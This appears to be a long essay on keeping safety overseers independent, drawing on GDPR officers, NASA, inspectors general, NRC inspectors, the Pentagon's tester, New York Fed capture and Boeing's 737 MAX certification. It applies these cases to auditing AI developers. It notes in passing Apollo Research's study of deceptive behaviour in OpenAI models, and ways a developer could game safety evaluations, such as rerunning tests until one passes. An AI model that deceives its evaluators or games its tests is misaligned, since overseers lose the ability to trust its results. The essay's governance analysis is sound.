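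### Europe's data protection officers

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires many organisations to appoint a data protection officer, who advises them on the law and checks whether they follow it. The requirement applies to public bodies and to companies whose main business involves monitoring people or handling sensitive data about them on a large scale. The officer may be an employee or an outside contractor.

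Article 38 of the GDPR forbids an organisation from instructing its data protection officer on how to carry out the officer's tasks, and from dismissing or penalising the officer for performing them. The officer reports directly to the highest level of management. The organisation must involve the officer in data protection matters in good time and provide the necessary resources and access. But the officer only advises, and cannot stop a company from launching an unlawful product against that advice.

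The ban on dismissal depends on the employer's reason, so it has the same weakness as the whistleblower laws. A company can say that it is restructuring, and the officer must show that the real reason was her work. German law offers more protection. A company that is legally required to appoint an officer can end that person's employment only for just cause, meaning a reason serious enough to justify dismissal without notice.

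The engineering company Leistritz challenged this rule. In July 2018 it had dismissed its data protection officer, who was also its head of legal affairs, less than six months after she took on the data protection role. The company said it was outsourcing the work. The lower German courts ruled that a reorganisation was not just cause. Germany's Federal Labour Court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether national law could protect officers even from dismissals unrelated to their data protection work. In June 2022 the Court of Justice ruled that it could, as long as the protection did not undermine the GDPR's aims. For example, a country could not force a company to keep an officer who lacked the necessary professional qualities or failed to do the job.

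In the second case, X-FAB Dresden removed its data protection officer because he also chaired the works council, and the company considered the two posts incompatible. In February 2023 the Court of Justice again accepted Germany's requirement of just cause for dismissal. It also ruled that an officer has a conflict of interest if another post involves deciding the purposes and methods of processing personal data. It left German courts to apply this test, and that June the Federal Labour Court decided that a works council chair normally cannot be the data protection officer.

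Leistritz shows how a rule can protect an overseer without requiring anyone to prove retaliation. If a similar rule had covered the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, the company would have had to show just cause for firing them, whatever its motive. The X-FAB test would be awkward for AI developers because it bars the person who checks an activity from also deciding how to carry it out. Anthropic's appointment of its chief science officer as Responsible Scaling Officer in 2024 would probably have failed an equivalent test for model training.

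### The quality unit in a drug factory

US federal rules require drug manufacturers to have a quality control unit with the authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, labels and finished products. The unit must review each batch's production records before the company releases the batch, and the company must investigate any unexplained discrepancy. EU law requires a named individual, the qualified person, to certify each batch before release.

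Suppose a batch of tablets dissolves too slowly in a laboratory test. The production manager wants to ship it anyway because a hospital is waiting. The quality unit first checks whether the laboratory made a mistake, such as using the wrong solution. If it finds one, it can discard the result and repeat the test. Otherwise, the company can't keep testing new samples until one passes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) calls this practice "testing into compliance", and a federal judge criticised it in a 1993 case against the manufacturer Barr Laboratories. An AI developer that reruns a marginal safety test until the score falls below the threshold does much the same thing, but no rule comparable to those for drug manufacturing forbids it.

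The rule that creates the quality unit does not specify who appoints or dismisses its head, so a company could put a pliable person in charge. The unit's independence comes mainly from the requirement that someone approve each batch in records that an FDA inspector can read. An executive who wants to release a bad batch has to find someone willing to leave evidence of approving it.

This kind of veto works well for tablets because the manufacturer sets specifications in advance, with the regulator's approval for new drugs, and a laboratory can measure whether a batch dissolves within the permitted time. Tests of AI models seldom produce such clear results, and the company may change the threshold on its own. A developer could still require its evaluation team's signature before a release, but the team would need to use far more judgement than a drug laboratory. Internal auditors would have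 to give up their usual role to hold this veto, since they would otherwise later audit their own decisions.

### NASA before and after Columbia

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on February 1, 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its left wing during launch, and the heat shield turned out to have a hole in it. Engineers wanted images of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not pursue their requests.

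NASA had safety staff at the meetings where managers and engineers discussed the foam that had struck Columbia. In its August 2003 report, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that these staff had gone along with the analysis instead of challenging it. The board attributed this partly to how NASA had organised them. The safety organisation depended on the shuttle programme for its resources and could not do detailed analyses of its own, so pressure over cost and schedule could influence safety decisions even if no manager intended it.

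The investigators recommended a separate engineering authority that would control technical requirements and any waivers from them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for the programme's costs or schedule. The investigators also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own resources and direct authority over the shuttle's safety staff.

In 2003 NASA set up an Engineering and Safety Center that could run its own tests and analyses. It later gave designated engineering and safety officials "technical authority", which meant they were funded separately from the programmes they checked and could take disagreements up to the agency's head. In June 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery because more foam might come loose. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them, and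 the flight returned safely. He went ahead partly because the crew could shelter on the space station if the shuttle was damaged.

A risky launch can go well, so that outcome does not show that Griffin was right. But he knew about the objections, had to answer them and publicly took responsibility for the decision. In 2003 the safety staff had raised no such objections. Separate funding and the ability to do independent analysis helped make dissent possible. A developer that let its evaluators report to the board but gave them no computing budget would have copied only part of the remedy.

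### Internal audit for AI developers

When Schuett proposed internal audit for AI developers, he found no public sign that any leading developer had an audit unit. He argued that directors need one because they work part-time and depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. A head of audit tells the board how far to trust the head of risk's assessment of how dangerous a model is.

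The internal auditors Schuett proposes would examine how the evaluation team chose its tests and ask what it had left out. They would sit in on discussions of the results and challenge biased interpretations. They would attend other meetings, interview staff and read documents to find out whether the company was following its safety framework or only meeting its formal requirements. Employees afraid of their managers could bring concerns to the auditors, who would take them to the board.

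*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out design choices for internal audit. It is partly a guide to a commitment in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. An audit can examine the model itself, the systems around it or the way the company makes decisions. Model audits address the danger most directly, but they need scarce experts, can delay a release and go out of date as people find new ways around the safeguards. System audits cover such things as who can copy a model and whether anyone monitors its use. Audits of decision-making are the cheapest and stay valid longest, but they may miss technical failures. Equifax, the credit agency, for example, had risk registers and written procedures before its 2017 data breach but left a known software flaw unrepaired.

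Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists when necessary. Employees know the company and can work within its security systems, while outsiders add expertise and credibility. The head of audit could withhold the most sensitive material from the specialists and give them a summary instead. A fully outsourced unit is quicker to set up and looks more independent, but the company would have to share more secrets with outsiders, and the provider might also hope to sell it consultancy. A company can change its arrangement later, as the British bank Monzo did when it moved most of its outsourced audit work in-house between 2018 and 2024.

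Companies usually audit high-risk areas once a year, which may be too slow for AI. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so three could come out between annual audits. Even a rapid review, which gives only limited assurance, takes six to eight weeks, or 38% to 51% of the time between releases. Gomez and colleagues therefore suggest annual audits for stable matters such as the board's role, more frequent audits for selected high-risk areas, and automated checks for systems that produce continuous records, such as access logs.

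Auditors' conclusions also depend on what information they can see. The table summarises what Gomez and colleagues think an audit would lose without each type.

| Information | Examples | Security risk | What auditors lose without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | Low | A sound audit plan and any serious check on decision-making |
| Procedural | Evaluation methods, system documentation | Moderate | The ability to judge whether controls are well designed |
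| Operational | Interviews, incident records | Medium to high | Evidence that the controls work in practice |
| Technical | Model weights, logs, test results | Highest | Assurance about the model, and much of the assurance about its systems |

A company can give auditors partial technical access. When Apollo Research studied deceptive behaviour in two OpenAI models, it could read their internal reasoning for a limited time and at a limited rate. If auditors still cannot get enough technical evidence with this kind of access, Gomez and colleagues want them to say openly that they can offer only limited assurance.

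Both papers acknowledge that managers could still influence the auditors. Schuett adds that this influence is often informal, and that every audit unit constantly struggles to stay independent. At an AI developer, the auditors might come from the research teams and hope to return to them. Gomez and colleagues warn that people who helped design a safeguard may later audit it, and recommend a cooling-off period. Similarly, when a head of audit temporarily runs another part of the company, the Institute of Internal Auditors requires a third party to provide assurance on that area during the assignment and for 12 months afterwards.

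Auditors' shares in their employer may be a greater problem than old loyalties. Gomez and colleagues say that in-house auditors need insulation from incentives tied to the development or release of models. To follow this advice, a developer would probably have to pay its auditors mostly in cash rather than shares, and would then struggle to recruit the few people who understand both AI and auditing. Schuett expects a shortage of such people and suggests training auditors in AI and AI specialists in auditing. He also considers outside auditors a necessary complement to internal ones and does not think society should rely on companies to set up audit units voluntarily.

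### Could auditors question the evaluators' technical judgement?

Suppose the hypothetical team whose model scored just above the threshold on laboratory protocols reruns the test four times, gets one score below the threshold and reports a pass. An auditor with no training in biology could find the five runs in the logs, learn who ordered the extra ones and see whether the team had set a rule for reruns beforehand. She could also check whether the summary for executives mentioned the four higher scores.

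But the auditor could not tell whether the questions covered the step where amateurs usually fail. If the team had chosen the wrong questions but followed every procedure, her audit would find nothing wrong. NASA's safety staff had a similar problem in 2003, when they attended the right meetings but could not independently test the engineers' analysis.

Auditors can review technical judgement if they have specialists and enough evidence. Gomez and colleagues give the example of METR's review of how OpenAI tested whether outsiders could retrain its open model gpt-oss-120b for dangerous purposes. METR examined the method from documents and made recommendations without access to the model's weights. With more access, an audit unit could rerun a few important tests using its own questions. Schuett also suggests that auditors use early test results to predict later ones. If the predictions fail,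 the company has less reason to trust its tests to predict how a model will behave in the real world.

A developer might object that this would create a second evaluation team. The two teams could disagree about a difficult scientific question, and the directors, who know less than either, would have to choose. Few people specialize in such tests, so the auditors might also be former colleagues of the people they were checking and miss the same problems.

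If the auditors conclude that the evidence does not support a pass, the board can order another test or delay the release to collect more evidence, without having to settle the science. Auditors who judge only the strength of the evidence also stay out of the release decision. They could check procedures for every major release and save technical reviews for results near a threshold, new types of test and cases in which managers have overruled the evaluators. The head of audit would have to choose what gets a technical review, because managers could steer the specialists away from the weakest results.

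## What makes a statutory inspector independent?

Legislation fixes a statutory inspector's appointment, powers and duties, so a company cannot remove the inspector's protections as it can most of those it gives its own auditors. The threat to the inspector's independence comes from people in government who can dismiss the inspector, withhold the budget or disregard the statute.

Three American offices depend on different protections for their independence. Inspectors general look for waste, fraud and abuse inside federal agencies. Resident inspectors of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) work full-time at nuclear power plants. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions before the armed forces buy them in bulk.

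| | Inspectors general | Nuclear resident inspectors | Director of Operational Test and Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | By the President with the Senate's consent, or by the agency head | By the NRC, as career staff | By the President with the Senate's consent |
| Removal | At most large agencies, by the President, after 30 days' notice to Congress with reasons | By the NRC, under civil-service rules | By the President, who must give Congress the reasons |
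| Reporting | To the agency head and Congress | To an NRC regional office | To the Secretary of Defense personally, and to Congress |
| Access | The agency's records | The plant, on the same terms as regular employees | The department's test records, and observers at tests |
| Compulsion | Subpoenas, but no power to make the agency act on findings | The NRC can fine an operator or shut a plant | Must approve test plans; full production waits for the Director's report |
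| Publication | Most reports go online within three days | The NRC publishes inspection reports, except on security | Annual report, with classified material removed |

### Inspectors general

In the 1970s, congressional investigators found widespread mismanagement at the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, and weaknesses in the units that audited it. They recommended putting those units under one official who would report to the department's secretary but not run any programmes. Congress tried this at two departments, then extended it to 12 parts of the government in the Inspector General Act of 1978. The United States now has 70 inspectors general under various laws, according to *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government*, a Congressional Research Service guide for members of Congress. The President appoints half of them with the Senate's consent, mostly at large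 agencies. The rest are mostly at smaller bodies, and the head of each body appoints its inspector general.

An inspector general answers only to the head of the agency or the officer next in rank. Under the Inspector General Act (text on GovInfo), neither may stop the inspector general from starting or finishing an investigation, or from issuing a subpoena during one, except for national security reasons at some agencies. The inspector general can also access the agency's records directly, take statements under oath and hire staff without the agency's approval.

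But an inspector general can only recommend changes, and an agency may ignore the recommendations. The Act makes ignoring them awkward by involving Congress. Twice a year, the agency head must forward the inspector general's report to Congress and may add comments but not change the text. The inspector general reports especially serious problems to the agency head in a "seven-day letter", which the agency head must send to Congress unaltered within seven days. If OpenAI's executives had to forward an evaluator's warning to the Safety and Security Committee within a week, the committee would learn of it without having to know what to ask for.

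Congress can also see when an administration tries to underfund an inspector general, because the President's budget must include the amount the inspector general originally requested. If the amount the President proposes would substantially inhibit the inspector general's work, the budget must also include the inspector general's comments.

Removal procedures vary more than the other rules. At a smaller agency led by a board, two-thirds of the members must agree in writing to dismiss the inspector general. At the Postal Service, seven of the nine governors and three members of a separate regulatory commission must agree, and they may dismiss the inspector general only for cause, such as neglect of duty. An AI developer with a board could copy either procedure for its head of evaluation, and a chief executive who wanted to dismiss that person would then have to persuade the board.

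The President can remove the inspector general of a large department alone and without cause. During his first term, Donald Trump gave Congress the required notice before removing permanent inspectors general, but justified each removal by saying that he no longer had confidence in the official (Congressional Research Service, *Presidential Removal of IGs Under the Inspector General Act*). Congress tightened the law in 2022, and the President must now send both chambers a "substantive rationale, including detailed and case-specific reasons" 30 days before a removal (Congressional Research Service, 2025). Members of Congress cannot veto the removal, but they have a month to find out what the inspector general was investigating and to object.

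### The dismissals of January 2025

On January 24, 2025, four days after returning to office, Trump dismissed inspectors general across the government without giving Congress notice. Press reports put the number at 17, and the Congressional Research Service counts 18. They included all but two of the inspectors general at cabinet departments. Each received the same two-sentence email, which cited "changing priorities" and dismissed them immediately. The agencies then cut off their access to devices, networks and buildings.

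The senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee wrote to Trump asking for the missing notice and reasons. Eight months later they had received no reply, according to CBS News' *Judge won't reinstate 8 government watchdogs fired by Trump*. The White House publicly called the dismissed officials "rogue, partisan bureaucrats" but did not give Congress reasons for firing any of them.

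Eight of the inspectors general sued in February 2025, asking the court to declare the dismissals ineffective, let them return to work and award back pay. Government lawyers replied that the President could remove them without showing cause and did not have to wait 30 days, as The Independent's *Federal judge refuses to reinstate eight former inspectors general fired by Trump* reports.

On September 24, 2025, Judge Ana Reyes called it "obvious" that Trump had violated the Act, but refused to reinstate any of the eight. A court normally grants an injunction only to prevent irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not later put right. Reyes concluded that losing the 30-day notice period was not irreparable. If she reinstated the eight, Trump could send Congress his reasons and lawfully remove them a month later. She postponed a decision on back pay because the Supreme Court was about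 to consider the President's removal powers in another case.

The lawsuit was still open on July 20, 2026, when Reyes told both sides to prepare requests for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) and to schedule a conference for late August. The docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Storch v. Hegseth*, which runs to July 22, lists no appeal against her refusal to reinstate the inspectors general.

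The ruling follows from how Congress wrote the law. The notice period mainly serves Congress, which can use it to question a removal, but the inspectors general were the ones who sued, and they had lost only a month in office. Congress could have provided that a dismissal has no legal effect until the 30 days have passed, or let an inspector general stay at work while a court considered the case. A contract for an AI developer's head of evaluation could have the same flaw. If it entitles the board to 30 days' notice but has no provision for what happens when the chief executive fails to give it, the likely result is a dispute about compensation.

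Limiting removal to specified causes would give inspectors general stronger protection, but some observers quoted by the Congressional Research Service argue that it could keep a poor one in office. An elected President also has a better claim to choose officials than a company executive has to choose the people who check the company's safety. Neither point justifies Trump's failure to give reasons and wait a month.

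Lawfare (2025), a publication on law and national security, argued two days after the dismissals that the inspectors' independence depended less on legal protections than on whether Congress defended them. Congress controls confirmations, spending and its own investigations, and could have used these powers to penalize the White House for the dismissals without a court's help. Instead, the Senate began confirming replacements. By late September 2025, it had approved a new inspector general for the Department of Veterans Affairs, where one of the eight plaintiffs had worked.

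Most of the posts stayed vacant for more than eight months, according to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities (2025), a policy research group. Acting inspectors general have the same legal powers as permanent ones but are easier to replace. Trump replaced the Education Department's acting inspector general after he told Congress that officials were obstructing an inquiry into staff cuts. Government Executive's *Fired watchdogs can’t be reinstated despite Trump’s ‘obvious’ law breaking, court decides* (2025) notes that the law permits this if the replacement already works in an inspector general's office.

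The administration also interrupted the publication of reports without altering any of them. In September 2025 the White House budget office declined to release money that Congress had approved for the inspectors general's coordinating council. The council shut down for more than a month, which took offline the website that collects inspectors' reports and several pages where the public could report fraud. Many reports were unavailable online even though the legal duty to post them within three days was still in force.

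### What the Supreme Court changed

On June 29, 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the President may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. Congress had allowed their removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Court overruled Humphrey's Executor v. United States, the 1935 decision that had upheld this restriction.

The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove the officials who use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that executive power includes making binding regulations, deciding cases within an agency and suing in federal court. Dozens of commissions do some of these things, so the ruling also puts their members' protection from removal in doubt.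 On the same day, the Court let the Federal Reserve's governors keep their protection because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition".

Most presidentially appointed inspectors general had no protection of this kind, so the ruling matters to them mainly because it may stop Congress from adding any. The ruling also does not settle whether Congress may require the President to give notice and reasons, a requirement that slows a removal but does not forbid it. Reyes may have to decide that question if the government keeps arguing that the requirement is unconstitutional.

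If Congress created a five-member AI commission with the power to license models and fine developers, the President could probably dismiss a member who opposed a favoured company's release under the Slaughter ruling. Congress could still require Senate confirmation, a minimum number of members for any decision, or a supermajority that included members of both parties. These rules make it harder for a President to get a commission to approve something, but they can also leave it unable to act. The constitutional objection does not apply to a law protecting a private company's evaluators, since they do not exercise the President's power.

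Officials lower in the hierarchy may now be better protected from dismissal than their superiors. The Court did not decide whether Congress can still restrict the dismissal of "inferior officers", who are supervised by a more senior official. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026) report in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* that a district judge upheld such restrictions in the first case on this question after Slaughter.

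After Slaughter, a federal judge in New York ruled that the Justice Department had unlawfully fired Maurene Comey, a career prosecutor to whom it gave no reason. CBS News' *Maurene Comey, James Comey's daughter, was unlawfully fired, judge rules* reports that he reinstated her retroactively, with back pay from July 2025 until December 20, when she accepted another job. Unlike the inspectors general, she could rely on civil-service law, which limits the grounds for dismissal as well as the procedure. But the decision came months after she took that job, and the government intends to appeal, according to The Pulse of NH's *Judge rules Trump DOJ ‘unlawfully’ fired Maurene Comey*.

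### The Pentagon's weapons tester

Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because the armed services had been testing the weapons they wanted to buy. In operational tests, ordinary troops use a weapon under conditions close to combat. A missile that hits its target on a range may miss when a tired crew fires it in the rain at an enemy jamming its radar.

By law, the Director reports to the Secretary of Defense personally, without any other official's review or approval. The Director is also independent of the officials who develop and buy weapons. An admiral who wants a new ship can dispute the Director's findings but cannot edit them before the Secretary reads them. Safety staff at AI developers rarely have this kind of reporting line.

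The Director's control over test plans may be even more useful. Operational testing of a major weapon cannot begin until the Director has approved the plan, including its funding, in writing. This makes it harder for a manager to plan a test that is too short or too easy to reveal problems. The Director can also see all the department's relevant records and send observers to the tests.

Before the Pentagon moves a weapon from limited to full production, the Director must report to the Secretary and Congress on whether the tests were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. The Secretary can go ahead despite an unfavourable report, but Congress will already have the Director's assessment.

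The Pentagon can buy many weapons before it approves full production. When it approved full production of the F-35 fighter in March 2024, Lockheed Martin had already delivered nearly 1,000 of them, including aircraft for allies. The rule had delayed the formal decision for years without stopping the purchases it was meant to control. An AI developer could evade a similar rule by calling a release to millions of users a limited preview.

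On May 28, 2025, the Defense Department announced that Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered the office to shrink from 94 people, not counting contractors, to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. He also ended its contractor support. Hegseth said an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year. Some of the work may well have duplicated the armed services' own tests.

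But the order cut the government staff by about half while leaving the office's legal duties in place. The Director can still demand all records of a test but has fewer people to read them. With fewer specialists, the office may approve a weak test plan because nobody had time to find the gap in it. An outsider who checked only the statute would notice no change, because the Director's title, access and reporting line would be the same.

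This kind of shortage also weakened NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident. A law can guard against it by setting a minimum budget or staffing level, or by requiring the overseer to certify each year that the office can do its job. Inspectors general have some protection because Congress sees their original budget requests. A developer could let its head of evaluation tell the directors how much computing power and time the team asked for and how much it got.

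### Inspectors who live near the reactor

NRC resident inspectors see an operator's work firsthand every day. They walk through the plant, watch tests and maintenance, and read the operator's records of faults. Specialists from the regional office visit to inspect areas that need more expertise, such as radiation protection.

Section 50.70 of the federal nuclear regulations requires an operator to give resident inspectors immediate, unfettered access equivalent to that of regular plant employees. Inspectors must still prove their identity and follow the site's rules on security, radiation and personal safety. The NRC said it emphasised equivalence with employees because commenters on the draft rule had recommended it. Both sides can judge a restriction on inspectors by comparing it with the access employees have. If a maintenance worker can enter a pump room without an escort, for example,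 the operator has little excuse for making an inspector wait for one.

Operators still tested the wording on access. In October 1979 Wisconsin Electric Power wrote to the NRC after an inspector questioned the access procedures at its Point Beach plant. The NRC's position was that inspectors must have immediate, unescorted access except in certain areas. Embedded evaluators at AI developers have borrowed the phrase "employee-like access", but an evaluator who thinks the company has interpreted it too narrowly must usually appeal to that same company.

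The operator also has to provide office space on site. The suggested size is 250 square feet, and an NRC official has the power to approve the space, according to the copy of the rule on CustomsMobile, a website that republishes regulations. The NRC supplies the furniture and communications equipment. If an inspector used the operator's telephones and computers, the operator might have a record of every worker who called with a concern.

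Power plant operators must also ensure that their staff do not announce an inspector's arrival or presence unless the inspector asks them to (FindLaw, *Code of Federal Regulations Title 10. Energy § 10.50.70 Inspections*). In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. A call from the front gate announcing an inspector would have given them time to wake up. Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, by contrast, gives OpenAI advance notice of some conversations with staff.

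Resident inspectors are federal employees paid by the NRC. Operators cover most of the cost through annual fees and hourly charges for inspections, but the money goes to the Treasury and Congress sets the NRC's budget, so an operator cannot withhold an inspector's pay. Inspectors may not own shares in the companies the NRC regulates. NRC policy has also limited them to seven years at one plant, to keep them from growing too close to its staff.

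An inspector who finds a problem reports it to the regional office. The NRC can then cite the operator for a violation, impose a fine or order the plant to shut down. Refusing to let an inspector in would also be a violation. These penalties make the right of access credible, but only if senior officials are willing to impose them.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) hesitated to shut the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Boric acid leaking from the cooling system had been eating through the steel lid of the reactor vessel for years while the NRC's resident inspectors worked on site. The operator's records from 2000 included a photograph of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but the inspectors did not recognise its importance. In late 2001, NRC staff became worried about cracks in the lid and drafted an order to shut the plant by the end of the year, but the NRC let it run until mid-February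 2002. Workers then found a cavity in the lid the size of a football, where less than a centimetre of steel lining was holding back the reactor's high-pressure water.

The NRC's inspector general concluded that the wish to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown had strongly influenced the decision to wait. The NRC's chairman disputed this. Inspectors with excellent access had missed the evidence, and officials with the power to close the plant had delayed using it. Better access rights would not have fixed either failure. The public learned how the agency had made its decision because the inspector general could examine the NRC's records and report separately to Congress.

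The NRC's commissioners have also become easier to remove. Trump dismissed one of the five, Christopher Hanson, in June 2025, a year before Slaughter. The NRC makes binding rules and punishes private companies, so the Court's reasoning in Slaughter probably applies to it. A resident inspector might therefore keep a career post and unrestricted access to a plant while the President replaces the commissioners who decide how to act on the inspector's findings.

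### Capture at the New York Federal Reserve

Daily contact with the same managers gives resident inspectors information, but it also gives them reasons to get along with those managers. Inspectors need their help to understand complicated systems and may hope to work for them later. Bank examiners face the same pressures. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises several of the largest American banks, has assigned teams of examiners to individual banks.

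After the 2008 financial crisis, the New York Fed's president, William Dudley, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia Business School and former banker, to find out why its supervisors had missed so much. In confidential interviews for Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009), many staff described a culture in which examiners deferred to the banks, sought consensus and feared contradicting their superiors. One interviewee reported seeing regulatory capture set in within three weeks on the job.

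Beim's interviewees said that an examiner who needed information from a bank might avoid angering the executives who supplied it. Another might soften a criticism so that colleagues would agree to it, and after several managers had reviewed the wording, little of the criticism was left. The interviewees did not describe bribery. Beim recommended that the New York Fed hire expert examiners who would speak up, and that it encourage them to disagree.

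Carmen Segarra, a lawyer with experience in bank compliance, joined the New York Fed in October 2011 as one of a new group of specialists. It assigned her to Goldman Sachs, where she examined how the bank handled conflicts of interest. She concluded that Goldman lacked an adequate firm-wide policy. Her superiors disagreed, and she says they pressed her to change her finding. The New York Fed dismissed her in May 2012.

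Segarra sued in 2013, claiming that the New York Fed had fired her for refusing to change the finding. A judge dismissed the case in 2014, and she lost her appeal the following year. The law she relied on protected bank examiners who reported possible violations of a law or regulation, but the Federal Reserve guidance behind her finding was only advisory. An AI evaluator who reported that a developer had ignored voluntary guidance could also be unprotected under a similar law.

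She had also secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In September 2014 the news organisation ProPublica and the radio programme This American Life published excerpts. In one excerpt, the senior New York Fed official at Goldman described a transaction between Goldman and the Spanish bank Santander as "legal but shady". The examiners questioned Goldman about it at a meeting, but afterwards a colleague worried that pressing too hard might discourage the bank from sharing information.

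The New York Fed rejected Segarra's allegations and said it had dismissed her because of her performance. The recordings cannot settle that dispute, because they cover selected meetings and a supervisor may overrule a new examiner for good reasons. Goldman said it did have a policy on conflicts of interest, so the disagreement may have been partly about what counted as an adequate policy. The recordings are better evidence of the habit Beim had described, since in them examiners weigh keeping a bank's goodwill against asking it a direct question.

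Defending the New York Fed before a Senate subcommittee in November 2014, Dudley compared a supervisor to a fire warden, who makes sure that a building is well run so that it does not catch fire. On this view, a cooperative relationship can be a sensible way to get problems fixed early. It works less well when the bank disagrees that there is a problem, because the examiner then has to give up some of the bank's goodwill to press the point.

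Rotating inspectors is one remedy for capture. The Federal Reserve generally limits the leaders of a bank's supervisory team to about five years. This breaks up comfortable relationships, but a new examiner may take a year to understand the bank and will depend on its staff for explanations until then. Rotation also does little if capture can set in within weeks. AI evaluators would have fewer places to rotate to, because there are only a handful of leading developers, while the NRC can move its inspectors among dozens of plants.

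Cooling-off periods are meant to keep inspectors from favoring a firm in the hope of a job there. Since 2005 federal law has barred senior bank examiners, for one year after they leave, from working for a bank they supervised. The Federal Reserve extended the restriction to more of its staff in 2016. Such rules also have to be enforced. In 2014 Goldman Sachs hired a former New York Fed examiner, Rohit Bansal, and assigned him to advise a bank he had recently supervised, although the New York Fed had told him he could not yet work on that bank's affairs. He also obtained confidential supervisory documents from a former colleague. Goldman paid New York's state regulator $50 million in 2015 to settle the case.

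A longer ban would weaken this incentive more but would make recruitment harder. Few people understand a large bank's trading operations, and fewer would accept a government salary if they then had to stay out of their profession for three years. Even fewer people can test the most capable AI models. A regulator could pay former evaluators during the cooling-off period, as some companies pay departing executives not to join a competitor.

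Separate review lets an examiner stay close to the bank without having the final say. Since 2010 a Federal Reserve committee has compared the largest institutions and overseen their supervision. Its members come from the board in Washington and several regional Reserve Banks. Officials who do not work alongside Goldman's staff can ask why the examiners there accepted a practice that was criticised at other banks. But they can question only what reaches them, and if the team inside the bank has removed the strongest criticism to reach consensus, the committee will not see that anyone disagreed.

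After Segarra's recordings became public, the Federal Reserve's board ordered a review of whether decision-makers were hearing examiners' divergent views. A simple safeguard is to let an examiner attach to the team's conclusion a signed dissent that managers may answer but not remove. Decision-makers would then see the disputed evidence and could send another specialist to check the bank's records before deciding who was right.

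## How do regulators oversee safety staff whom the company employs?

Even on-site government inspectors depend on a company's engineers to explain what they have built, so some regulators rely on the company's own safety staff. In the United States, Boeing employees decide on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) whether parts of Boeing's aircraft meet federal safety rules. In Britain, nuclear operators employ internal regulators to challenge their managers, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) assesses whether these internal regulators are independent and competent enough. Both groups work for the companies they check, as an AI developer's evaluators do, but a public body with legal powers also checks them.

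### How Boeing employees act for the FAA

A manufacturer can't sell a new airliner until the FAA approves the design by issuing a type certificate. Congress lets the FAA delegate much of the checking before approval. For decades the FAA appointed individual engineers to do it, many of them manufacturers' employees, and each had a contact at the agency. In 2005 it created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which authorises a company to do the checking through a unit of its own staff. The stated aims, in the FAA's *Establishment of Organization Designation Authorization Program* (2005), included standardising oversight and letting more organisations do more kinds of work.

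Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Organization Designation Authorization* (2005), Boeing must write a manual that covers the unit's tasks, its place in the company and the procedure for appointing its members. The FAA must approve the manual before it grants any authority.

Boeing then chooses the members. While developing the 737 MAX, it could appoint them with little FAA involvement. By 2019 it had about 1,500, all of whom it paid and supervised. They answer to the FAA for delegated work but typically communicate with it through a company employee called an ODA administrator, according to *Organization Designation Authorization*, an overview by the law firm Adams and Reese.

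For each new aircraft, the FAA decides which checks to do itself and which to delegate. Suppose it delegates the check on a cargo door latch. Boeing's designers produce drawings, calculations and test results, and a unit member compares them with the regulations. If the latch complies, the member signs an approval, but only after the FAA has made any findings it reserved for itself. Boeing must keep the evidence behind the approval so the FAA can later see who approved the latch and why.

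The FAA reviews the unit's work, concentrating on the riskiest parts, and decides whether to issue the type certificate. It can inspect Boeing's premises and records at any time, and can suspend or end the authorisation for any reason. Boeing must give unit members enough authority to do the work and protect them from conflicting duties and other interference. These rules date from 2005, so they were in force the whole time Boeing was designing the 737 MAX.

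### What Boeing's representatives knew about the 737 MAX

Two 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the 737 MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing. By November 2016, four months before it approved the design, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. These figures come from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. The FAA had intended delegation for well-understood or low-risk designs. But a review team it commissioned after two 737 MAX crashes found that the agency had at first kept responsibility for the safety documents on MCAS, a flight-control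 system, and later delegated that responsibility to Boeing.

The same team counted 45 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 24 were engineers, and only six of those were senior. There were more than 60 Boeing representatives for each engineer.

Some of Boeing's representatives knew about the dangers of MCAS. In a flight simulator, one of the company's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and he considered the result catastrophic. The test cast doubt on Boeing's assumptions about how fast pilots would react. Several representatives knew about the test, but none told the FAA, because no rule specifically required them to. In 2016 another representative asked whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Boeing reviewed the question, found "no real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments, but the FAA never heard about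 his concern.

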